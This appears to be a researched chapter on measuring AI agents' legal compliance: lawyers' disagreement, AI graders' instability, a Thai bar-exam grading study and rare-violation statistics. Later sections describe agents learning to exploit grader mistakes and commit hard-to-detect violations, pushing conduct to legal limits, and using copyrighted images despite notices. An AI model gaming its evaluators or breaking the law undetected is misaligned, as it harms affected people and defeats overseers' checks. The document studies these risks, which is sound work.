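If two lawyers disagree because one follows a rule's wording and the other its purpose, the most direct remedy is to tell both which method to use. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the rules developers write for AI systems. It used 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023, such as a duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity".

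The study simulates a panel of reasonable interpreters. An interpretation counts as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical support, and is logically consistent. Every panelist was a language model, so the results show how models disagree and may not apply to lawyers.

He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share P(y) of the panel gives the answer y, the entropy is:

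H = −Σ P(y) × log₂ P(y)

For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 when the panel is unanimous and 1 when it divides evenly. With five interpreters, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 and a three-to-two split 0.97. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer the majority gives, so a panel that is unanimously wrong also scores 0.

In the first experiment, five open-weight models judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with a rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations when the models had no instruction on how to read the rules. He and colleagues then tested the five rules with the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations. They gave the models either no instruction or one of 12 interpretive constraints, which are instructions on how to read the rule. Under the "narrow" constraint, the models were to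 follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and under the "broad" one, the rule's purpose. The other ten came from traditional maxims of legal interpretation, such as treating a list as complete.

| What the rule requires of a response | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
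| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Make few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Most instructions reduced the average entropy and a few slightly increased it, but no single instruction was best for all five rules. Disagreement remained considerable even under the best instruction. Allowing interpreters fewer methods can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that it can't. If 11 of 12 methods give "compliant" and one gives "non-compliant", the entropy is 0.41. Restricting interpreters to two methods, one that gives each answer, raises it to 1.

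The rule about assumptions shows why lower entropy isn't enough to establish that a judgement is correct. The models agreed more when they followed the rule's wording and also when they followed its purpose, even though the two methods can lead to opposite judgements on the same response. Lawyers would probably also agree more if researchers told them all to read "necessary" strictly, or all to read it loosely. That agreement wouldn't show which reading was correct, and courts haven't settled on one method that a benchmark could adopt.

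### Rewriting the rule

In their other experiment, He and colleagues changed the text of the rules, a process they call rule refinement. One model judged each response 12 times, once under each interpretive constraint, to simulate 12 interpreters. A smaller model suggested new wordings for the five rules these interpreters disagreed on most. In one version, the smaller model produced ten candidates in each round, and the software kept the one that caused the least disagreement. In another, the researchers trained the smaller model with rewards for reducing disagreement and for changing few characters.

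They tested the revisions on the same 5,000 conversations, which weren't used in the rewriting. The table shows the best of the revisions that most of the seven human annotators said didn't substantially change the rule's meaning.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
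| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

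These are very large reductions, but some of the revised rules require less. A pasta recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it complies with the original first rule, but it obviously complies with the revised one. The next two revisions also turn what could be a positive duty into a prohibition. Most everyday conversations have nothing to do with torture or religious freedom, so nearly every response may comply with such a prohibition, leaving interpreters little to disagree about.

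A rewriting process rewarded only for low entropy would score best with a rule that every response satisfies. The reward for small edits was meant to prevent this, but inserting the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse a rule. The human check was a better safeguard. It rejected many revisions, and only one of the five rules that the model rewrote by prompting alone passed. He et al. acknowledge that refinement makes judgements more consistent but doesn't guarantee that the rule still does what its author intended.

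AI developers can accept such a change because they wrote the rule and can decide they want the new version. Legislators can amend a statute, and some regulators can issue binding guidance on it. The makers of a compliance benchmark can do neither. If they replace "necessary" data with "no more than five fields from each customer's record", lawyers will agree on nearly every transcript, but the score will measure compliance with the five-field rule rather than with the law. It could pass an agent that took five fields it didn't need and fail one that took six it did need.

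The benchmark's makers can still use the method to find where a rule is unclear. If a small change in wording removes most of the disagreement, the original wording probably caused it. They could then report results under each plausible reading, or keep only the cases that have the same answer under all of them.

### When agreement rises but accuracy doesn't

A design that gets every lawyer to reason the same way also makes their mistakes less independent. Under the error model, each lawyer is right on 88.7% of the 100 transcripts, and a majority of three is right on about 96.5%. If all three instead apply the same chart identically, and it gives the wrong answer on ten transcripts, they agree on every transcript and each lawyer's accuracy rises to 90%. But the panel's accuracy falls to 90%, and adding more lawyers who apply the chart the same way would not raise it.

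Graders may also converge without a chart if they know that researchers want them to agree. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) had pairs of people judge whether someone had broken a rule. When participants had an incentive to give the same answer but couldn't communicate, they relied more on the rule's literal meaning. People may disagree about a rule's purpose, but its wording gives them an obvious way to coordinate. A team that calculates alpha every week and discusses each disagreement could create a similar incentive. Its graders might all label Fuller's war memorial a violation, because a truck is plainly a vehicle and each expects the others to say so.

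Hannikainen and colleagues also found that legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set aside their own moral view of an act when judging whether it broke a rule. Lawyers may therefore agree partly because they share this professional habit. The habit could well be correct, since the law often requires it, but the agreement it produces isn't independent evidence that the habit is correct.

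An instruction can also improve labels in ways that agreement figures don't measure. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz asked 339 legal practitioners to apply ambiguous rules to four invented cases. One case asked them to decide whether leaving containers of drinking water outdoors was littering. Half the participants read that the water was for hikers and half that it was for drug smugglers, which made no difference under the rule. The practitioners favoured the more sympathetic party in two of the four cases. This bias was weaker among those told to follow the text's plain meaning than among those told to consider the drafter's intention or good policy.

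Katz also found that the plain-meaning instruction didn't work by making the rule clearer or the decisions more predictable. It seems to have removed an irrelevant influence without making decisions more consistent in that way. But the participants had no legislative history, so those told to follow the drafter's intention had to guess at it. They might have shown less bias with real evidence of what the drafters wanted.

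Researchers can test a chart or reading instruction by giving it to a random half of their lawyers. If it mainly prevents oversights, the lawyers who use it should usually reach the same answers as the majority of a large panel working without it. If it replaces the legal question with a simpler one, the two groups will differ repeatedly on the same kind of case, such as files that an agent opened but didn't use. An independent lawyer can then check those cases against the statute without seeing the chart or instruction.

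## Whether AI graders can get past lawyers' disagreement

Decision charts and reading instructions are meant to make several lawyers judge alike. An AI grader seems to offer an easier way to get consistent grades, since one model can grade thousands of transcripts cheaply and without fatigue. Models may also eventually surpass the lawyers who check them in legal knowledge. Lawyers' disagreement would then matter much less, provided someone could show that the model was better.

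Some experiments support this hope. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy didn't, whereas sympathy had some influence on the judges. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges in another experiment reached inconsistent results about which jurisdiction's law applied and sometimes made legal or factual errors. A grader that ignores sympathy would avoid the bias Katz found among legal practitioners.

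Researchers usually check an AI grader by comparing it with experts, and the results are mixed. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Kappa was 0.452 on the one yes-or-no style category they shared with the AI grader. The paper calls this "substantial", but it is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which used the entrance exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, the AI examiner gave too much credit for style and length and sometimes rated answers with fatal flaws as nearly passing.

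### Consistent answers and correct ones

An AI grader can give different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each, and its verdict varied on ten of the pairs. The same chatbot won overall every time, so the instability affected individual verdicts more than the final ranking.

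Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, ran a similar test on law. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and had a language model summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side. They then asked three models from 2024 who should win each case, putting the question to each model 20 times. Claude 3.5 chose each side at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%.

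A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. The outcome of one case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was more extensive than "necessary", and all three models answered yes in some runs and no in others.

The three models mostly wavered on different questions, so their wavering was not a reliable sign that a case was contested. All three gave unstable answers on only 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Stable answers didn't mean that judges agreed, either. Judges had split on every question in the set, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer 20 times on nearly 90% of them.

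Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models in nine ways and found that small changes in wording, such as ending with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", could reverse a model's answer. The models' answers correlated at most moderately with those of ordinary people. This comparison is a fair test of whether a model knows a word's ordinary meaning, but not of whether it would agree with lawyers.

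A grader that always gives the same answer could still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), the small model Qwen-3.5-4B answered 30 questions about contracts twelve times each. It was right every time on 17 of them, but on two it gave the same wrong answer all twelve times.

Two AI graders that are each consistent can also contradict each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. Either would look very reliable if researchers checked only whether it repeated its own answers. The question is partly about business and ethics, so the gap probably exaggerates how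 far the models disagree about law. But anyone who chose one of them as a grader would also be choosing its answer.

### Three Thai examiners and 26 models

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of human and AI graders on contested legal material. It used a mock session of the Thai bar examination in which 42 students and legal practitioners answered three questions on partnership and company law. Eight language models also answered the questions, without the examiners' knowledge.

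Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote the questions and model answers. The examiners and 26 language models all graded the same 15 answers, which came from five candidates, one of them Claude 4.6 Opus. Each grader saw the question, the official grading regulation, the model answer and the candidate's answer, but not the other graders' scores. The examiners did not practice grading together beforehand, because the researchers wanted to measure the disagreement that practice might have removed.

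The regulation sets a score from 0 to 10 according to whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 if the reasoning is "unusable", 5 to 6 if it is "acceptable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good". The regulation doesn't define these words.

This table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the examiners and for three leading models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro), which the researchers chose before seeing any scores.

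| Answers graded | Three examiners | Three leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (5 answers) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 (5 answers) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Questions 1 and 3 together | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

People and models agreed equally well on questions 1 and 3 taken together. Almost all of the difference comes from question 2, in which a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette hadn't yet published it. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The seller can demand payment from the company, because section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects outsiders who act in good faith.

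Three candidates reached that conclusion without citing section 1023/1. Their scores were:

| Grader | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Examiner A thought that leaving out the decisive provision made the reasoning nearly worthless. B and C gave credit for explaining the substance of the good-faith rule without giving its number. Both readings are coherent, and the regulation doesn't specify which is correct. The explanations from the three leading models all mentioned the missing section, so nobody had overlooked it.

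Akarajaradwong and colleagues classed 22 of the 26 models as close to the majority reading because they averaged at least 5 on these three answers. Three more fell between the readings. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, which averaged 2.33, came near Examiner A, and only on two of the three answers. No model of any size, maker or price held the minority's reading on all three.

However, the cut-off of 5 is generous. By their published averages, 16 of the 26 models fell within the 6 to 8 range that B and C used. On the first answer, the three leading models all scored the reasoning as "acceptable", a middle rating that no examiner gave. Many of the models therefore seem to have compromised, leaning towards the majority's reading without fully adopting it.

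The comparison between the leading models' alpha of 0.77 and the three examiners' alpha of 0.36 also needs care. Examiners B and C had an alpha of 0.76 with each other, so the leading models agreed about as well as two people who shared a reading. The 22 models classed with the majority had an alpha of 0.56. With only 15 answers, the true gap between the leading models' alpha and the three examiners' could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.76.

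The study also cannot establish how common Examiner A's view is among Thai examiners. One of the three examiners held it, which is consistent with a share of the profession anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If one in ten examiners held the view, 26 independent graders would all miss it about 6% of the time, and language models are far from independent. The safer conclusion is that a benchmark with only AI graders would have missed a disagreement that the three examiners revealed.

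Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. They accept that people and institutions do this all the time, but point out that a court or agency normally gives its reasons and allows a challenge. The models might have been able to describe Examiner A's reading if asked, but the Thai prompt required a single score.

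AI graders may also be a poor substitute for lawyers in probability scoring, which depends on how much opinions vary. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models tracked people's judgements fairly well, but their answers varied much less. If models' answers also vary less than lawyers' do, a panel of models would make contested cases look clear.

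### Why choosing the best match favours the majority

Researchers commonly pick the AI grader that agrees most with a human panel. On the three disputed Thai answers, this method would favour some readings over others before anyone had considered which was right. The table shows how far, on average, three hypothetical graders would be from the examiners' combined scores.

| Hypothetical grader | Distance from the examiners' mean | Distance from their median |
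|---|---|---|
| Scores exactly like Examiner A | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Scores exactly like Examiner B | 1.6 | 0 |
| Gives all three answers a 5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

A grader that follows the majority's reading easily scores best if the gold label is the median. If the label is the mean, the best score goes to a grader that gives everything a 5, which none of the examiners did on these answers. Examiner A's reading scores worst in both cases, so a model that applied it would probably never become the grader.

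If Examiner A is right about how the regulation should work, the selection process would throw out the only models that graded these answers correctly. A model that understood the law better than all three examiners would face the same problem, because each improvement on their judgement would lower its score.

Weak agreement with human graders doesn't prove that a model grades worse than they do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three senior law students and three frontier models grade GPT-5.4's reasoning in free expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI graders agreed with one another but only weakly with the students. Raina and colleagues conclude that they are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. That is a sensible default, but the comparison alone can't rule out that the models graded some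 answers better than the students did.

### Model errors or doubtful gold labels

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, the French study of implicitly applied articles, also examines whether models fail on the same cases that divide lawyers. Its benchmark pairs 1,015 court passages with articles of the Civil Code. Agreement between the two annotators had a kappa of 0.33, and a third lawyer settled their 339 disagreements. All three co-wrote the study.

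The best ensemble combined four models with a classifier trained on the gold labels and had an F1 of 0.70. It produced 66 false positives, finding an application where the gold label was negative. About two-thirds of these (45) were on disputed pairs, which make up only a third of the benchmark.

Those proportions exaggerate the effect, because a false positive is possible only where the gold label is "no", and the disputed pairs contain 314 of the 565 such labels. The false positive rate was still higher on disputed pairs, at 14.3% compared with 8.4% on the others. Seven of the nine individual classifiers also had significantly higher rates on disputed pairs.

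The third lawyer answered "no" in 92.6% of the disputes, but in every dispute one of the first two lawyers had said "yes". On all 45 of these false positives, the ensemble therefore agreed with one trained lawyer and disagreed with two. With a more lenient third lawyer, many of these errors would have been counted as correct. The other 21 false positives are better evidence of mistakes, because the ensemble contradicted both of the original annotators.

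In one disputed case, a court called a copy of a credit agreement "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from article 1361. The ensemble and one annotator took this as an application of the article. The other annotator and the third lawyer disagreed, because consumer credit has its own rules of proof in a separate code. Another lawyer could look up those rules. If they govern the case, the ensemble mistook shared wording for an application of the article.

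Other disputes are harder to resolve. The third lawyer classified 43% as involving passages that described facts or a party's claims without judicial reasoning. But a court often applies a rule by finding that the facts meet it, so a sentence that looks like a finding of fact can also apply the law. The researchers leave open whether such cases are truly ambiguous.

The way the benchmark's pairs were chosen complicates any answer. OpenAI's o3 screened 40,566 candidate pairs, and the benchmark includes only some of the 4,206 to which it answered "yes". Every pair whose gold-standard answer is "no" is therefore one that o3 got wrong, and models that work like o3 will probably get many of these pairs wrong too.

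The screening also made disagreement among the lawyers more common in the benchmark. As a check, the same lawyers labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected and found no applications among them. The first two annotators agreed on 98 of those 100, compared with 66.6% of the benchmark. By selecting near misses that are easily mistaken for applications, o3 may have created some of the link between lawyers' disagreements and models' errors. Two models with different designs showed the same link, but the researchers tested them on the same filtered pairs, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of the filtering. The study is good evidence that lawyers and models find some of the same cases difficult, but weak evidence about how often either would go wrong on ordinary court decisions.

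### Whether models can tell which rules need judgement

AI graders would be safer if they could recognise contested questions and pass them to lawyers. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested the closely related ability to distinguish rules that need only a fixed check, such as a duty to keep logs for 24 months, from rules that need judgement, such as a duty to make an "adequate" disclosure. Four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus) sorted 832 conditions into these two groups. The conditions came from sources including the EU AI Act, guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA and the operating rules of an AI credit agent.

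The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious examples, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On the 231 conditions from regulatory texts, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classed 41 of these conditions as checkable, while Llama classed 145, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. The two models seem to have judged similarly which conditions were more mechanical but applied very different thresholds, as a strict and a lenient lawyer might.

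Picking the stricter model wouldn't solve the problem, because the order reversed on the credit agent's 73 rules, where GPT-4o classed 62 as checkable and Llama classed 48. These rules often seem mechanical because they name data fields. One, for example, forbids the agent to record a customer's consent without having obtained it. A program can easily check whether the consent field is set to "true", but the agent fills in that field itself, so the check would show only what the agent recorded.

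Rhodes also gave the models much more detailed instructions with worked examples. The models then agreed on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disagreed on, but were right on only 57.7% of them. Answering "checkable" for all 71 would have scored 74.6%. Most of the reference labels for these texts came from another language model, so the accuracy figures are less reliable than the agreement figures.

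The instructions forbade hedging, so the models had no way to express doubt. Rhodes therefore goes too far in treating their confident, contradictory answers as evidence of a defect rather than reasonable doubt. The models are also old by 2026 standards. But the practical risk is still clear, because no lawyer will ever see a question of judgement that a grader wrongly treats as a simple check.

### How to recognise a grader better than lawyers

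If a model understands the law better than a panel of lawyers does, its agreement with the panel won't reliably show this, so researchers need other evidence of its ability.

One option is to show the model's reasons to the lawyers who disagreed with it. If those reasons cite an exception they missed, the lawyers can find it in the statute and change their labels. But a persuasive argument can be wrong. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert found nothing unsound in arguments that reached opposite conclusions, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to prefer longer answers.

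A fair test would therefore also give lawyers who agreed with the model an equally polished argument for the opposite answer. If 60% of the lawyers who disagreed with the model and 55% of those who agreed changed their labels, the model would merely be good at arguing. Its answer would have much better support if the figures were 60% and 10%.

The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), researchers replaced the legal authority in a question and checked whether the verdict changed. Six small open models changed their verdicts in only 31% to 59% of cases. Lawyers can still judge a model's arguments on their merits, but this possible mismatch makes it riskier to read its reasons on 50 cases and then trust its verdicts alone on the next thousand.

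Researchers could instead record the model's and the lawyers' answers before a court rules, then check whose answers matched the rulings more often. This test doesn't rely on lawyers to decide which answers are correct, but it needs many rulings. If a model matched 60% of rulings and a lawyer 55%, and their mistakes were unrelated, researchers would need about 1,500 rulings for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Courts are unlikely to produce that many on the AI Act soon.

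Old rulings are plentiful but less useful because models may have memorised them. Raina and colleagues found this in early trials, especially with famous cases, and switched to recent ones. GPT-5.4 then matched the court in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on its instructions. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%. With an expert's step-by-step instructions, the students' average rating for thorough reasoning rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the model matched the court in one fewer case. That drop means little with so few cases, but it is a reason not to use either measure as a substitute for the other.

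Rulings may be even less informative on cases that divide judges. The three models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested matched the court's decision 46% to 54% of the time, but matched one another 70% to 79% of the time. The models may have agreed because the summaries favored one side, or because similar training gave them similar leanings. Even if a model predicted such rulings well, that would show only that it could predict courts, since on Hart's account there may have been no right answer before the ruling, and on Dworkin's the court may have got it wrong.

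The most promising approach is to break a legal judgement into parts and test the model on the parts that someone can check. Rhodes gives the example of a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking whether the disclosure was on time only requires comparing dates, but deciding whether the conflict was "material" takes judgement. If a model regularly catches missed deadlines and repealed provisions that a panel overlooked, and lawyers confirm each one, it is better than the panel at that part of the work. Grossman and Cormack's results suggest that this part can be large, since most of the overturned labels they reviewed were plain mistakes. Lawyers should decide which parts are checkable, because Rhodes's models did badly at this.

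Success on the checkable parts is only weak evidence of better judgement on the rest. The Thai examiners all had the same answers and the same law, and they still disagreed about how much a missing citation should affect the score. If the regulation leaves that open, even a model that knew all of Thai law couldn't derive the right score from it, but the Bar Council could settle the question by adding a sentence about missing citations.

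## What a lawyer-graded compliance score can and cannot establish

How much lawyers' disagreement limits a compliance score depends on what the score is for. A company choosing between two agents only needs to know which one breaks the law less often. A regulator deciding whether to let an agent process benefit claims needs to know how often that agent breaks the law, and labels that are good enough for comparing agents can be nearly useless for this. A developer training a model on the grades needs them to penalise unlawful conduct without discouraging lawful conduct.

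Ranking is the least demanding of these uses. The search systems Voorhees tested stayed in almost the same order when the assessors changed, and AI agents should too if the lawyers' mistakes affect them all alike. A shortage of test cases can be a bigger obstacle than disagreement. When Lichkovski and colleagues ranked seven models from 2025 in *EU-Agent-Bench*, a computer applied a fixed rubric, so there was no disagreement between graders. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first, complying with EU law in 55.3% of trials, and Qwen3 14B came last with 38.1%. But the 600 test requests were rewordings of 60 originals. With a margin of error that accounts for this similarity, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from 46.1% to 64.5%, and it was clearly ahead of only the bottom two models.

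### When violations are rare

Ranking gets much harder when violations are rare. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks and breaks the law in 1% of them. Lawyers grade every task, catch 90% of the violations, and wrongly flag 5% of the tasks completed lawfully. They flag 90 of the 100 real violations and 495 of the 9,900 tasks completed lawfully, or 585 in all. The measured violation rate is almost six times the true one, and about 85% of the flags are false alarms.

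| True violation rate | Real violations flagged | Lawful episodes flagged | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 5.85% |
| 0.5% | 45 | about 498 | about 5.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 5% |

An agent that breaks the law half as often therefore looks only slightly better. Researchers would need about 46,000 episodes from each of the agents in the top two rows to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. With perfect graders, they would need about 4,700 from each.

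Researchers can correct the measured rate if they know how often the lawyers make each kind of mistake:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of violations caught − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. Assuming a rate of 4.5% instead of 5% raises the estimate to 1.6% of episodes, and assuming 5.5% lowers it to 0.4%. To measure the false alarm rate to within half a percentage point, researchers would need about 7,300 episodes that they already knew were lawful. They could use obviously lawful ones, but lawyers seldom flag those, so the measured false alarm rate would be too low and the agent's estimated violation rate too high.

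A cheaper remedy is to send the flagged episodes to a second lawyer, mixed with some unflagged ones so that the lawyer doesn't assume they are all violations. If the second lawyer makes mistakes at the same rates as the first, and independently, they will also flag about 106 of the 585 episodes, and 81 of those will be real violations. But if the 495 false alarms came from a strict reading that both lawyers share, the second lawyer would flag nearly all of them too.

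### Failing a system is easier than passing it

Some legal scholars want governments to use scores like these to decide which agents people may deploy. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue for "law-following AI", meaning agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. For some high-stakes settings, especially in government, they propose requiring agents to reach a minimum score in a compliance evaluation before deployment. Kolt and colleagues suggest certification in high-risk fields, and "safety cases", in which a developer gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is lawful enough to release.

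A pass mark requires an accurate estimate of an agent's absolute violation rate, which is very hard to get when violations are rare. The graders above would measure a 5% rate even for an agent that never broke the law, so no agent would pass a 1% limit. Even faultless graders who found no violations in 300 episodes could conclude only that the true rate is probably below 1%. An agent with a rate that low could still break the law thousands of times a year if it handled a million tasks.

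A score can much more easily establish that a system isn't lawful enough than that it is. In *Copyright-Bench* (Hui et al., 2025), agents picked copyrighted photographs in 38% to 50% of tasks when the request didn't mention copyright. If lawyers had graded those tasks and wrongly flagged 5% of the lawful ones, their errors would explain very little of that result.

### Scoring only the clear cases

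*Copyright-Bench* avoids lawyers' disagreement by scoring only clear cases. Hui and colleagues paired each public-domain photograph with a similar-looking copyrighted one. An agent could reliably tell them apart only by reading the copyright notice in a file's metadata (the descriptive information stored with it). The notice also determined each photograph's label, so the agent's choices could be graded without a legal opinion on each one.

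The agents were evidently able to comply much more often than they did by default. When the request included an instruction to respect intellectual property, Claude 4.5 Opus's violation rate fell from about 38% to 11%, and Llama-4-Scout's from about 50% to 25%. Among people doing the same tasks, the rate fell from about 36% to 2%, but each human figure comes from only about 15 people, because the 176 participants were spread over 12 combinations of task and instruction.

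The researchers also read the records of 100 violations. In about 45% of them, the agent had never opened the metadata. In another 25% or so, it had read the notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed the user had already licensed a picture in the project folder. Some lawyers might sympathise with that assumption, since companies buy licences from stock photo libraries. The violation label is right only because the benchmark's makers stipulated that the company had no licence. Such a case can be much less clear to a lawyer who has to find out the facts.

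A high score on clear cases also does not show how a system would perform on harder ones, and readers may not realise how easy the cases were. Guha and colleagues describe a press release in which the legal software company Paxton AI announced an accuracy of over 94% on a test of whether one court case had explicitly overruled another. The test was so easy that programs that only check which words appear in a text score almost perfectly. A lawful system should pass a test made up of clear cases, but some unlawful systems will pass it too.

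### Keeping to the clear core and the cautious reading

For many purposes that may be enough. Most of what an agent does is plainly lawful or plainly unlawful, even though the disputes that reach appeal courts are hard. Kolt and colleagues treat compliance with the law as a lower bound on acceptable conduct, and a lower bound can be useful without settling every borderline case. O'Keefe et al. add that some laws matter far more than others, so it is much more important for an agent to avoid murder than jaywalking. The most serious prohibitions also tend to have the clearest core, as Hart said of the rule against killing.

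The results from 2025 support this argument. Agents broke fairly clear rules so often that developers could have made them much more lawful without settling any question lawyers disagree on. Unclear law doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance rate hardly changed when Lichkovski and colleagues gave it the text of the relevant EU legislation.

When the law really is unclear, an agent can act on the cautious reading and do only what nearly every competent lawyer would accept. O'Keefe et al. quote a proposal from the forecasting report *AI 2027* that military AI systems could stay out of an ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. In ordinary work, an agent could ask first or share less data, which would have prevented the dispute over the performance dates.

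Grading an agent against the cautious reading can greatly overcount violations if an objection from any lawyer on the panel is enough to count an episode as one. If five lawyers each wrongly flag 5% of lawful episodes, independently of one another, about 23% of lawful episodes would draw at least one objection. In the 10,000 episodes, the panel would report about 2,340 violations when there were only 100. Requiring two objections reduces this to about 324, but it also misses real violations that only one lawyer notices.

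The agent also has to work out what the cautious reading is. O'Keefe et al. consider letting it rely on its own legal judgement, but worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, which ties it to a human authority. The prediction would need limits, because an agent shouldn't treat an action as lawful just because it could hide the evidence or bribe the judge. Many rules that bind governments are also unlikely to come before a court, so for some of the most sensitive uses the agent would have no ruling to predict.

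### Why agents may end up at the margin

A capable agent under pressure to get results may produce far more contested cases than a random sample of ordinary conduct would contain. If a law limits something that helps the agent reach its goal, such as collecting data or making optimistic claims about a product, the agent will often do best by going as close to the limit as it can, as companies do when they hire tax advisers. Lawyers disagree most about conduct near that limit.

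Training on the grades could make this worse. Random false alarms would mostly slow training, since unlawful conduct would still be penalized 90% of the time and lawful conduct only 5%. Systematic mistakes do more damage because a model can learn to exploit them. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who train for a high compliance score may unintentionally steer their systems towards violations that are hard to detect.

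The rare-violation example shows how this could mislead a buyer. Suppose one agent has learned to avoid blatant violations but still breaks the law in 1% of episodes, in subtler ways that the lawyers catch only 30% of the time. The lawyers would flag 525 of its 10,000 episodes. They would flag about 543 for a second agent that breaks the law half as often but in the ordinary, easily noticed way, so the first agent would get the better score. Kolt and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with red-teaming, in which people deliberately search for failures that the benchmark misses.

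Agents may also do things that the law has never dealt with. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines a company founder who hands market research, product design and an investor pitch to a team of AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. One agent scrapes websites, another searches patent databases for ideas, and a third writes glowing forecasts. Whether they have broken the law depends partly on the facts and partly on how the law treats AI agents, which is unsettled because lawmakers didn't have them in mind. Lawyers grading these agents would have few precedents to guide them.

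Lawyers may disagree, for example, about whether an AI system can have intent, which many offences require. O'Keefe et al. suggest that, for some laws, a benchmark could ignore the agent's state of mind. American law, for instance, makes it a crime to obtain property with a written statement that one knows to be false. A benchmark could check only whether the agent made false statements to obtain property. An agent that never did so would comply whether or not AI systems can have intent. However, the test would be stricter than the law, because it would also count innocent mistakes as violations.

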